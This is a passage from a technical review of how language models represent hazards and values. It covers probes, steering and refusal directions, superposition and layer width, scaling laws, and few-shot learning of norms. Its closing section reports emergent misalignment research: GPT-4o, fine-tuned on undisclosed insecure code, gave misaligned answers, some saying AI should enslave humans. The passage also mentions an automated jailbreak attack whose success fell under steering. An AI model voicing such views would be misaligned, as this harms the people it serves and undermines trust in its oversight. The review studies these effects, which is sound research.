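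Even if all 55 hazards share one direction, that direction doesn't hold everything the model represents about them. When the team removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left, accuracy fell only from about 90% to 87%. The new probes also resembled one another, though less closely than the originals did.

The common direction affects behaviour. Steering Llama away from it raised the share of safe responses to a set of harmful prompts from 89% to as much as 100%, with a small loss on a test of general knowledge. It also cut the success rate of an automated attack from 94% to 50%. In Qwen2-7B, the same attack succeeded every time with or without steering. The Llama results make it likely that the direction partly represents general harmfulness, but they don't show how well the model keeps the hazards apart.

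The two probe studies also count dimensions differently, so the five dimensions Reblitz-Richardson reports for the six foundations can't be compared directly with the one axis for 55 hazards. Reblitz-Richardson subtracts the average direction before counting. This removes the part the six directions share and leaves at most five dimensions, which six random directions would also span.

### What is left after general harm

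Matched pairs avoid most of the baseline problem. Park and colleagues used the same hazard list as Shah and colleagues but paired each harmful request with a similar harmless one, such as a request about illegal cannabis with one about heirloom tomatoes. They had 100 pairs for each of the 11 categories and another 100 drawn from all of them. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

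The difference between harmful and harmless activations gives one vector per category, v, and one general vector, g, from the mixed set. To isolate what is specific to a category, the researchers subtracted the part that points along g:

remainder = v − (v · ĝ) ĝ,

where ĝ is g rescaled to length 1. The remainder is perpendicular to general harm. If categories differed only in topic, adding a remainder to a harmless request should change what the request seems to be about without making it seem harmful.

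The researchers asked each model whether a harmless request could cause harm, with and without the remainder added, and the effect varied by category. The remainders for hate and harassment and for adult content produced the most false "yes" answers in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects, and the other five had little effect. The order was similar across the models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. Since the models come from three companies, the order probably reflects something about the categories or the text people write about them.

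The models did not always refuse the requests they judged harmful. In Qwen, the hate and harassment remainder raised the share of harmless requests judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points, yet the model refused only 1.0% of them when asked to carry them out. The remainder for illegal activity, which caused the 7.1% of refusals mentioned in the first section, raised the share judged harmful by only 5.1 points. The order of categories for refusals also varied more between models, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.80. A developer who relied on refusals would wrongly conclude that Qwen does not represent hate speech separately.

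Adding a remainder at one layer usually moved the activations in later layers towards those layers' general harm direction, and moved them further than adding random perpendicular directions did. The limits in the earlier sections describe interference within one activation vector. Two concepts that don't interfere there may still interfere after later layers process them.

The study shows what the remainders do but doesn't measure how large they are in normal use, because the researchers rescaled all of them to a fraction of the general vector's length. A remainder that is tiny in ordinary text would get the same push as a large one. Qwen also needed a stronger push than the other two models (0.6 of that length instead of 0.25), so the sizes of the effects aren't comparable across models. The researchers counted refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I cannot", which miss politely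 evasive answers. The 1.0% refusal rate may therefore be too low, though hardly by enough to close a gap of 60 points.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models refuse requests for many reasons besides harm, such as when a request is incomplete, needs abilities they lack or treats them as a person with a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 such kinds of refusal, using 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 benign ones.

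In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between the 11 directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Directions for harmful content were more similar to each other than to those for incomplete or impossible requests. By this measure, the model represents the reasons for refusing quite differently from one another.

When used for steering, however, the 11 directions had mostly similar effects. The test set had 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, selected so that the unsteered model refused half of each. Steered with any of the directions, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 93% of the benign ones, so accuracy stayed at about 50%. Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B behaved similarly, except that the direction for incomplete requests had a much weaker effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen.

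The wording of the replies did change with the direction used. With the direction for incomplete requests, the model replied briefly that it didn't understand. With the direction for requests that treat the model as human, it stressed that it was an AI. An analysis with sparse autoencoders fits this pattern. It found a small group of features that recurs in all kinds of refusal and a larger group that is specific to one or a few kinds.

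The shared-baseline criticism also applies here. Ten of the 11 directions used the same pool of benign prompts, and the typical cosines are around the 0.5 that a shared baseline alone would produce. This bias does not weaken the claim that the directions differ, since without it they would probably differ even more. But it could help explain why they act alike, because if every direction contains the same component pointing away from prompts the model answers, adding any of them would push the model towards refusing. The strengths in the main comparison were also close to the maximum, where the refusal rate has no room to differ, although Joad and colleagues report the same trade-off at lower strengths.

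For an operator, the practical result is the same under either explanation. Suppose a company wants its assistant to be more careful with professional advice and steers it with the direction for that kind of refusal. The assistant will also refuse harmless questions of every other kind. The kinds of refusal can be read separately because their directions differ, but nobody can edit the model to strengthen one without strengthening the rest. The section on learning values from examples describes a related problem, in which training on one narrow kind of behaviour spreads to others.

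### Hazards that a probe finds and the model misses

A model may also separate a hazard well and still not act on it. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave models 400 messages and notes about patients and asked whether each case needed action. Physicians had judged 144 of the cases to contain a hazard, such as a drug interaction or an obstetric emergency, and the other 256 to be harmless.

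Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct flagged 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%, yet a probe on its activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98 on held-out cases. The researchers therefore tried changing the activations to correct the 79 misses while keeping the 65 correct detections. They also tested Steerling-8B, a model built around 33,732 named concepts that an operator can set by hand.

| Intervention | Misses corrected | Correct detections lost |
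|---|---|---|
| Setting named concepts (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Raising sparse autoencoder features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Adding a correction vector at layer 22 (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Adding a correction vector at layer 23 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Setting the hazard concepts in Steerling worked no better than setting random ones. The best setting even switched the hazard concepts off, which suggests that any disturbance would have changed some answers. The correction vectors in Qwen point from the average missed hazard to the average detected one. They helped only at high strengths, and even the best of them left 76% of the misses uncorrected, a poor result, especially since the vectors came from the same cases they were meant to correct.

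The AUC of 0.98 may also partly reflect where the texts came from. Of the 144 hazards, 132 were vignettes written by a physician, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A probe that recognised only the source of a text would reach an AUC of 0.83. Because that is below 0.98, the activations must also contain information about the hazards, but the probe's score within each source would be a better measure of how much.

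The 45% detection rate is also too low. The researchers counted a hazard as detected if the answer contained phrases such as "call your doctor", but the model often wrote something like "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better list of phrases raised the rate to 73%. About half of the apparent misses were therefore failures of the list, and some of the "corrections" may have been changes of wording. The sparse autoencoder was also weak. It was trained on the 400 test cases alone and had 1,455 active entries per token, compared with 50 in the Llama dictionaries.

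After these corrections, the model still missed 39 hazards, and a probe with near-perfect accuracy would catch most of them. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate alarm that sends such cases to a human. This use is more promising than steering because it only requires the probe to detect the hazard. The alarm would first have to be shown to work on real messages, and the test set contained only 12 real hazards.

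### Room to spare

None of the overlaps in these studies appears to come from a shortage of dimensions. In a layer of width 2,048, the cosines between six random directions have a typical magnitude of 0.022, and about half are negative. Packing a million features into the layer hardly changes that figure. The moral foundations have a mean cosine of 0.26, 12 times as large, and all of their cosines are positive. The non-moral concepts are in the same layer, but their mean cosine is only 0.013. If the layer were too full to keep concepts apart, the non-moral concepts should overlap more too.

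The overlap also changes during training, even though the model's width stays fixed. Reblitz-Richardson tracked the first 36,000 training steps of OLMo-2 1B and found that the mean cosine between the foundations rose from 0.06 at the start to 0.34 by step 5,000, then declined to 0.29. Yu and colleagues found that instruction tuning made care easier to separate from non-moral text in Llama-3.1-8B, by 0.35 standard deviations, but made all five foundations harder to separate in Qwen2.5-7B.

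The numbers of concepts are small compared with any of the main limits. A dimension for each of the 55 hazards would take up 1.3% of the example model's width, and even the Hebb rule could recall 123 unrelated memories without error. The only lower limits described earlier were for concepts that share a strong common part or vary enormously, such as the 41 clouds of unlimited size. How much concepts overlap or vary depends on what the model has learned and how people phrase things. For example, loyalty and authority may be hard to tell apart because people write about them in similar terms, which widening a layer wouldn't change.

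These measurements can't rule out a shortage of capacity that affects other concepts, or these ones in texts that activate more features. Such a shortage would cause interference that grows with the number of active features, k. Researchers could test for it by checking whether a well-tested probe, such as one for employment scams, makes more mistakes on texts that mention many unrelated things. The studies here all varied the concept, the model or the strength of an intervention, but not k.

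## What greater width changes

A company that wants its model to keep more values apart could build a wider one. Most of the limits described so far rise with width, but at very different rates. The comparison below widens the example model from 4,096 dimensions to 16,384, which is the width of Meta's Llama 3 405B according to *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast hardware can run language models.

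### How each limit grows

| Quantity | Growth with width d | Width 4,096 | Width 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrarily labelled situations per concept, no margin | d | 8,192 | 32,768 |
| Hopfield memories with a few wrong entries | d | 565 | 2,261 |
| Hopfield memories, all exact | d/ln d | 123 | 422 |
| Pairs of situation and verdict in one d × d matrix | d²/ln d | 628,000 | 8.4 million |
| Features, if 50 are active | exponential in d/k | 310 million | about 10⁵¹ |
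| Active features out of a million, typical inputs | d, up to logarithms | 62 | 224 |
| Active features out of a million, every combination | √d, up to logarithms | 6 | about 13 |
| Squared interference from 50 active features | 1/d | 0.012 | 0.003 |

The rows on features assume random directions and probes with well-chosen thresholds.

The largest growth is the least useful, because a width of 4,096 already has room for 310 times as many features as the example model is assumed to have, and nobody could train or store probes for 10⁵¹ features.

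The rise in the number of features that can be active at once matters more. The Gemma dictionaries average up to 141 active entries, which is too many for a width of 4,096 but well within the limit at 16,384. The gain is smaller against a user who searches for the worst combination of features. A text would need at least 14 active features, instead of seven, to defeat properly set thresholds.

The typical interference from 50 active features halves, from 0.11 to 0.055, which makes each reading more reliable. If a request only hints at a hazard and the model represents it at half strength, the hazard becomes as easy to read as a full-strength one was before. Closely related values also become easier to tell apart. If privacy and confidentiality have a cosine of 0.95, the example model confuses them in one text out of 13, and the wider model would do so in one out of 475.

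These gains depend on the cosine and the number of active features staying the same. Interference depends on k/d, the ratio of active features to width, so a model four times as wide would have just as much interference if it also represented four times as many features in each text. The sparse autoencoders for Llama can't show whether wider models represent more features at once, because the autoencoders' designers chose the number of active entries.

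Some limits stay the same as a network gets wider, such as the 125 memories that a Hopfield network can hold if each memory matches a common template on 60% of its entries.

A wider model also needs many more parameters. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the parameter count of a conventional transformer grows roughly as its depth times the square of its width. Quadrupling the width takes 16 times as many parameters if the number of layers stays the same. If the number of parameters is fixed instead, a model with 64 layers would have to shrink to four to become four times as wide. For norms that depend on several conditions, the loss of layers would outweigh the added width, since the model needs layers to combine those conditions.

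### Interference and prediction error

The last row of the table may help explain why larger language models predict text better. Their loss, which measures how badly they predict the next token, falls as a power law in model size. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) proposed in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that much of this improvement comes from reduced interference.

They started with the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, using 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024. On average, one feature was active at a time, and each active feature had a random strength between 0 and 2. Feature frequencies declined from the most common feature to the least along a power law, an exponential curve or a straight line.

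The researchers controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay. Ordinary weight decay shrinks the representation vectors, and with enough of it the network dropped the rarer features. They called this weak superposition. To produce strong superposition, they reversed the penalty so that it pulled every vector towards length 1, and the network kept all the features.

Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the dropped features. It equals their total frequency times 4/3, the average squared strength of an active feature. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^1.2 and a network of width d represents only the d most common features, the loss falls as 1/d^0.2, so quadrupling the width removes just 24% of it. The loss followed a power law only when the frequencies did.

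Under strong superposition, the loss comes from the squared overlaps between vectors, which average about 1/d at width d when the vectors spread evenly through the space. Quadrupling the width should therefore remove 75% of the loss. In the trained networks, the loss fell as 1/d to the power of 1.01 for exponential frequencies, 1.0 for power-law frequencies and 0.89 for linear frequencies.

Under weak superposition, a wider model should learn rarer concepts that a narrower one ignores. Under strong superposition, the narrower model already represents those concepts, and the wider one should read them with less interference.

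Greater width may not help every concept equally. In the strongly superposed networks, common features had long vectors with small overlaps, while rare ones had shorter vectors and larger overlaps, some of which hardly shrank as the width d grew. When feature frequencies declined very steeply, the rare features dominated the loss, and it no longer fell as 1/d. Liu and colleagues estimate that about d²/2 features can have small overlaps at once. That is 8.4 million for the example model, so all of its million features could have small overlaps. But the loss weights each feature by its frequency, so a 1/d decline in the loss is weak evidence about how separable a rare hazard concept is.

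In Guo and colleagues' version of the toy model, the loss fell as 1/d only once the network was wide enough to represent every feature, which for the example model takes a width on the order of 500. In narrower networks, extra width made little difference. In wider ones, the loss grew roughly as the square of the number of active features, so doubling the number of active features in a text would cancel most of the benefit of quadrupling the width. Liu and colleagues found that the loss grew only in proportion to the number of active features, but they tested no more than about seven.

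### From the toy model to language models

To see whether real models behave the same way, Liu and colleagues evaluated models from four open families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its row in the output matrix as that feature's representation vector. The output matrix turns the final activation into a score for every token.

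None of these vectors had a length near zero, so the models represent far more tokens than they have dimensions. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/d, with a lot of scatter. Guha also found that wider models tend to have smaller overlaps between embeddings, though few of the models had more than 6,000 dimensions. Neither trend is much evidence about the effect of training, because overlaps between random vectors shrink in the same way.

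The researchers then measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted the formula

loss = C/dᵃ + L₀.

The fit used the same C and exponent a for all models, but a separate L₀ for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection. L₀ covers everything that doesn't depend on size, including the inherent unpredictability of text. The best fit was a = 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for Chinchilla, a family of models from DeepMind, implied 0.88 ± 0.06. With an exponent of 0.91, quadrupling the width reduces the width-dependent term by 72% and leaves L₀ unchanged.

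Strong superposition predicts an exponent close to 1, but so do other mechanisms. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier theory in which many parts of a network perform the same task with independent errors. Averaging cancels these errors, so the loss also falls as 1/d. This theory applies mainly to networks with more parameters than their task requires, which may not describe language models, but it shows that the exponent alone isn't enough to identify the cause. Shi and colleagues similarly object that the measurements support one interpretation of the output matrix but don't establish why the whole network's loss falls. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss responds when researchers change the width or the feature statistics.

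In all four families, wider models generally also have more layers, so the fitted exponent reflects changes in both width and depth. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the loss from limited depth to be similar in size to the loss from limited width.

Two of the three authors, Liu and Gore (2026), later tried to separate the two effects in *Neural Scaling Universality*. They wrote the loss as a sum of terms, including one proportional to 1/d and one proportional to 1 divided by the number of layers. The formula fits the Pythia and Chinchilla models well, but they fixed the exponents in advance and fitted only the coefficients. They call the Pythia evidence on width and depth less conclusive than their evidence on training time. They also describe the mainstream alternative, that the power law comes from the data because models learn common patterns first and rarer ones as they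 grow.

If their formula is right, width accounts for two thirds of the size-related loss in a model with the best proportions, and depth for one third. Quadrupling the width alone would then halve the size-related loss but require 16 times as many parameters. Making the model 2.5 times as wide and 2.5 times as deep would require about as many parameters and remove 60% of that loss, so widening alone isn't the best use of extra parameters even for predicting text.

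### Twenty values on a circle

Loss is an average over all text, so it doesn't measure values specifically. A study by Abootorabi and colleagues comes closest to measuring how values change with model size. It uses the 20 human values from Schwartz's extended theory, which arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as achievement and dominance, are compatible, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. The researchers asked whether the directions for these values inside a model have the same arrangement.

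The dataset contains 26,428 questions, each with one answer that expresses a value and one that is neutral towards it. About 97% came from arguments that crowd workers had labelled with values, and the rest from psychological questionnaires. Language models wrote most of the neutral answers. In a manual check of 100 generated answers, 89 were valid.

1. Take 200 questions per value and average the difference between the activations for the two answers. This gives one vector per value.
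2. Subtract the average of all 20 vectors from each one and rescale the results to length 1. This removes whatever the 20 directions have in common, including most of the overlap that a shared baseline would create.
3. Calculate the cosine for each of the 190 pairs and compare their ranking with the theory's. Neighbouring values are 18 degrees apart on the circle, so the theory predicts the highest cosines for neighbours and the lowest for opposites.

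The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. People's questionnaire answers reproduce the circle only approximately, so a perfect score isn't a realistic target.

| Base models | Score by number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.25 (0.8 billion), 0.34 (2), 0.41 (4), 0.46 (9) |
| Gemma-3 | 0.13 (1 billion), 0.30 (4), 0.41 (12) |
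| Qwen2.5 | 0.24 (7 billion), 0.31 (14), 0.33 (32) |
| Gemma-4 | 0.38 (31 billion) |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.37 (8 billion) |
| Mistral | 0.32 (7 billion) |
| Falcon | 0.20 (7 billion) |

Within each family that the team tested at several sizes, larger models agree better with the theory. Across families, size predicts agreement poorly. Gemma-4-31B has almost eight times as many parameters as Qwen3.5-4B but scores slightly lower, at 0.38 compared with 0.41. The gap could be chance, since even 190 independent pairs would give each score a standard error of about 0.07. But the extra parameters clearly didn't produce the gain that the trend within Qwen3.5 would suggest.

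Other figures in the study are also reason to be cautious about small differences. A second table lists Llama-3.1-8B at 0.50 with the same method, which would put it above every model in the comparison. A separate measure compares the cosines within families of related values with those between opposing groups. It fell from 0.30 for the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma-3 to 0.27 for the 12-billion-parameter version, while the rank correlation rose.

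These comparisons don't isolate width, because larger models usually have more layers as well as wider ones, and different model families also differ in their training data. The same applies to the 1B and 7B versions of OLMo-2 in Reblitz-Richardson's work on moral foundations. Measuring the effect of width would require training models that differ only in width on the same data.

Instruction tuning offers a cleaner comparison because it changes a model's training but not its width. Abootorabi and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B before and after tuning. Their best method, which builds the value vectors from sparse autoencoder features, scored 0.51 on the base model and 0.33 on the tuned one. The score for the simple averages used in the table fell from 0.46 to 0.24, just below the 0.25 of the base model with 0.8 billion parameters, so tuning cancelled the whole gain from an elevenfold increase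 in size.

A higher score also doesn't mean that a model separates the values better. If the cosines matched the theory exactly, the cosine between neighbouring values would be cos 18°, or 0.95. At that overlap, telling two concepts apart takes 20 times the usual width if their vectors have equal length. The rank correlation depends only on the order of the cosines, so a high score can occur with overlaps this large or with much smaller ones. The study shows that larger models within a family arrange values more as people do, but it doesn't show whether they can also draw finer distinctions between, say, dependability and caring.

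### What steering one value does to the others

Abootorabi and colleagues also used the vectors for steering. They pushed a model towards each of 20 values in turn and tested how often it then chose the answer expressing each of the other 19, which gave 380 combinations. Some vectors have strong effects on every value and some values are easy to raise, so the researchers subtracted each vector's average effect and each value's average change, then looked at what remained.

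They compared seven steering methods. Four start from the differences between activations, as in the procedure above. With these, steering towards a value tended to raise its neighbours on the circle and lower its opposites, relative to the average effect. The researchers measured how steadily the effect declined with distance around the circle, again as a rank correlation. It was between 0.33 and 0.83 in Qwen3.5-9B and between 0.43 and 0.99 in Llama-3.1-8B. ("Lower" here is relative, and steering could still have raised an opposing value in absolute terms.)

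The other three methods search for any vector that makes the model choose the desired answers. In Qwen, they raised accuracy on the target value by 6 to 10 percentage points, compared with 9 to 12 for the first four. But their vectors showed no significant agreement with Schwartz's circle, and their side effects followed it weakly in Qwen and ran against it in Llama. Very different vectors can therefore have similar effects on the target value, and a developer who tests only that value won't notice the difference.

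Abootorabi and colleagues regard side effects that follow the circle as an advantage because they are predictable, but these effects still change values that an operator may want to leave alone. Achievement and dominance are neighbours, so an operator who steers an assistant towards achievement should expect some movement towards dominance. The 20 values therefore aren't fully separable by the standard of editability, which requires that an edit barely change the other readings. A wider layer would reduce random interference between the values, but these side effects follow the values' meanings, and a model that copied the human arrangement perfectly would presumably have them too.

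### How wide current models are

Among conventional, dense models, larger ones have usually been wider. Llama 3 70B has a width of 8,192, and Llama 3 405B has a width of 16,384. Most of the largest open-weight models of 2025 and 2026 instead use a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer contains many blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. A developer can add experts without widening the activation vector or greatly increasing the computation per token.

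A model can gain parameters without becoming wider, as DeepSeek's did between V3 and V4-Pro. DeepSeek-V2 has a width of 5,120, according to *Mechanistic Critics for Sample-Efficient NPU Design-Space Exploration* (2026). *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reports a width of 7,168 and 671 billion total parameters for V3. Its successor, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's report, gives the same width and the same 61 layers. The added parameters are in the experts, which increased from 256 routed experts per layer with 2,048 neurons each in V3 to 384 with 3,072 each in V4-Pro.

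| Model | Design | Total parameters | Width | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | dense | 70 billion | 8,192 | 80 |
| Llama 3 405B | dense | 405 billion | 16,384 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | experts | 236 billion | 5,120 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | experts | 671 billion | 7,168 | 61 |
| Solar Open | experts | 103 billion | 4,096 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | experts | 284 billion | 4,096 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | experts | 1.6 trillion | 7,168 | 61 |

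Width has not kept pace with total parameters. V4-Pro has four times as many parameters as Llama 3 405B but less than half its width. V4-Flash and Solar Open, both from 2026, are no wider than Llama-3.1-8B, so the example model's width of 4,096 is still current. Solar Open's developers expect to grow the model to about 200 billion parameters by adding layers (*Solar Open Technical Report*, 2026). Kimi K3, which *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes as the largest open-weight release as of July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 93 layers and 896 experts, 16 of which are active for each token.

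Adding experts raises some capacity limits but not others. The number of situations and verdicts a model can store grows almost in proportion to its weights, and extra experts add weights. But all the experts in a layer read from the same activation vector and add their results to it. V4-Flash has about 35 times as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B and could store far more norms, but 50 active features interfere with each other equally in both models if their directions are equally well spread. Liu and Gore expect the 1/d term in their formula to hold for mixture-of-experts models too, possibly with a different coefficient. If the coefficient stayed the same, the parameters DeepSeek added between V3 and V4-Pro would not have reduced the part of the loss that comes from interference.

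## Learning fine-grained values from examples

A layer can have room for a distinction that the model never learns. A clinic's assistant may represent "is a relative" and "is the legal guardian" in clearly different directions, but it still has to learn from training examples that guardians may see a patient's results and other relatives may not. A wider layer can also need more examples, because more rules then fit the same data.

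### A hidden boundary

The standard model of this problem is the teacher–student perceptron. The teacher is a probe whose d weights are hidden from the student. It labels n random situations "yes" or "no" according to which side of its boundary each activation falls on. The student is a second probe, fitted to those activations and labels. Some probe always fits because the labels follow a rule, whereas the Gardner limit concerns labels that follow no rule. The quantity of interest is therefore how often the student mislabels new situations.

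If two boundaries through the origin meet at an angle θ, they disagree only about activations in the two wedges between them, which make up θ/π of the total. An error of 5% therefore means the student's boundary is 9 degrees off.

Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in *Estimating Average-Case Learning Curves Using Bayesian, Statistical Physics and VC Dimension Methods*, compare two students. One picks a probe at random from all those that fit the examples. The other lets all the fitting probes vote on each new situation, which is the best possible method if the teacher was itself a random choice. With many examples per dimension, their errors are about

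0.62/α for the random fitting probe and 0.44/α for the vote,

where the load α is n/d. Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, give the second constant as 0.4417.

The two errors differ by a factor of √2, which follows from the overlap q in Gardner's calculation. The teacher also fits all the examples, so a random fitting probe has the same cosine, q, with the teacher as with any other fitting probe. Voting amounts to using the average of the fitting probes, and that average has a cosine of √q with the teacher. When q is close to 1, the angle between the average and the teacher is smaller than the angle between a random fitting probe and the teacher by a factor of √2.

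The error falls only as 1/α because labels become less informative as the student improves. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, and less if the student can already predict it. Haussler and colleagues' inequalities imply that when a probe chosen at random from those that fit the examples so far has an error of 5%, the next label carries between 0.1 and 0.29 bits on average. Halving the error takes roughly d bits, one for each dimension of the boundary. Since the information in each label shrinks roughly in proportion to the error, each halving takes about twice as many new examples as the one before.

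Other ways of choosing a probe can need many more examples. Aubin and colleagues give the rates for largest-margin and least-squares probes. *Neural networks* gives the rate for the Hebb rule, which here amounts to the difference between the average "yes" and "no" activations.

| How the student chooses its probe | Error at large load | Examples for 5% error, width 4,096 | Width 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
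| Vote of all fitting probes | 0.44/α | 36,000 | 144,000 |
| Largest margin | 0.50/α | 41,000 | 164,000 |
| Random fitting probe | 0.62/α | 51,000 | 203,000 |
| Least squares | 0.24/√α | 95,000 | 379,000 |
| Difference of averages | 0.40/√α | 261,000 | 1.04 million |

Quadrupling the width quadruples every requirement. If a company widened the example model to 16,384 dimensions but kept its 51,000 examples, a random fitting probe would misjudge about 18% of new situations instead of 5%. The formula in the table gives 20%, because it is slightly too pessimistic at such a low load. The Gardner limit also quadruples. Both increases happen because a probe with more weights can fit more labellings, including wrong ones.

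### Fewer dimensions than the width

This calculation assumes that activations vary equally in all directions, which real ones don't. Each of Reblitz-Richardson's six moral-foundation probes was trained on 2,048-dimensional activations from only 64 sentences. If those activations varied equally in all directions, even the best learner would misclassify about 45% of new sentences after so few examples, yet all six probes reached perfect test scores.

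If the situations vary in only D directions, D replaces d in the formulas. With 100 such directions, a random fitting probe needs about 1,240 examples to reach an error of 5%, whether the layer has 4,096 dimensions or 16,384. The teacher–student figures therefore best describe how many examples it takes to learn a value for which the model has no useful structure yet.

Training can create this structure. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) varied how much image classifiers changed their internal features during training. The more a network learned features suited to its task, the easier the activation clouds for different categories became to separate. But structure can also make some norms hard to learn. If guardianship hardly changes the activation, a probe has almost nothing to learn from, even if the few directions that do vary make other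 norms easy to learn.

### New concepts from a few examples

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, worked out when a handful of examples is enough to learn a new concept. They took ResNet50, an image classifier trained on 1,000 categories, and tested it on 1,000 new ones, such as the coati and the numbat. For each pair of new categories, they averaged the network's activations for a few pictures of each to get two prototypes, then assigned every test picture to the nearer prototype, without changing the network.

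This simple rule was right 92.0% of the time with one example per category and 98.6% with five. It was right only around 50 to 65% of the time when applied in an untrained network or directly to the pixels. The network had evidently learned features from the old categories that also suited new ones, and networks trained on more categories learned new ones better.

Their theory treats each concept as a cloud of activations. For concepts a and b with m examples each, the error on new cases of a is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds

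SNR = ½ [S + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] / √[1/(Dm) + V_b/m + V_a].

SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio. R² is the average squared distance of a case from its cloud's centre. The signal, S, is the squared distance between the two centres divided by R_a². Well-separated concepts have a larger signal, which makes them easier to learn.

The second term in the numerator is a bias against the more varied concept. With few examples, that concept's prototype is a poor estimate of its centre, so new cases can seem closer to the compact concept. The bias shrinks as 1/m. In one pair of flowers, the prairie gentian was classified correctly 87% of the time and the plumbago only 44%. The same bias could cause ordinary cases of a broad rule to be mistaken for a narrow exception.

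The denominator contains the noise. D is the effective number of dimensions in which cloud a varies, about 35 for ResNet50's layer of 2,048 units. A high D reduces this noise because distances from a new case to the examples vary less. Manifold capacity is higher when D is low, so a representation that keeps many familiar concepts separable may be worse for learning new ones. V_a and V_b measure how much the clouds vary along the line between their centres. More examples reduce the noise from V_b, but not from V_a.

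The formula shows roughly how many examples a new norm would need. The table assumes clouds of equal size with D = 35 and no variation along the line between the centres.

| Distance between centres, in units of R | Examples of each concept for 5% error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 3,100 |

Halving the distance takes 16 times as many examples. The clinic's assistant could learn the guardian exception from five cases of each kind if guardianship shifted the activation by half the typical spread among messages, but it would need thousands if the shift were a tenth of that spread.

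Variation along the line between the centres can increase the error. If the centres are 0.25 apart and the clouds vary as much along this line as in each of their other main directions, the error is at least 23% however many examples go into the prototypes. A maximum-margin probe can do better if a boundary separates the clouds, but it needs more examples to do so. In the image experiments, the two methods were about equally good with up to eight examples.

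Width hardly matters in this theory once it is much larger than D. A readout with access to only M randomly chosen neurons has an SNR of

SNR(M) = SNR(∞) / √(1 + D/M).

When D = 35, reading 200 neurons gives 92% of the full SNR, and reading 4,096 gives 99.6%. Going from 4,096 to 16,384 neurons would raise the SNR by 0.3%. This formula describes reading more neurons from the same representation, so a wider model might still do better if training gave it more useful features.

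A description can replace examples. Sorscher and colleagues used familiar categories to fit a rotation, a shift and a change of scale that mapped word vectors into the classifier's activation space. Classification using prototypes made from the names of new categories was correct 93.4% of the time, slightly more often than with prototypes made from a single picture. This suggests that a written principle could teach a model a value at least as well as one example, provided the model already represents the principle's terms well.

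It is uncertain whether norms behave like animals and flowers, because most pairs of image categories differ in many ways, whereas a norm and its exception may differ in only one condition. *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* (Schrage, Irie and Sompolinsky, 2024) applied the theory to Llama-3-8B and found geometric properties unique to language models. To use the table for a real norm, researchers would have to measure that norm's S, D and overlaps in the model concerned.

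### When training one value changes others

Examples of one value can also change a model's behaviour where other values are at stake. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the answers contained security holes that the model didn't disclose. None of the tasks concerned ethics or politics, but on eight selected open-ended questions, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. Some said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. It didn't appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. According to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the effect.

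One explanation is that the model already represents a general type of bad character and that narrow training strengthens it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect under other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models. They used sparse autoencoders to compare activations before and after fine-tuning, and found that a "toxic persona" feature controlled the misalignment most strongly and could predict which models would show it. They also found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored alignment.

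Studies of the weights support the same conclusion. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* found that different narrow tasks changed the weights in similar directions, and that blends of the resulting models were still harmful. Research listed by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, examined the adapters (small add-on matrices) produced by fine-tuning. Six of them contributed to general misalignment, while two affected only the domain of the training data.

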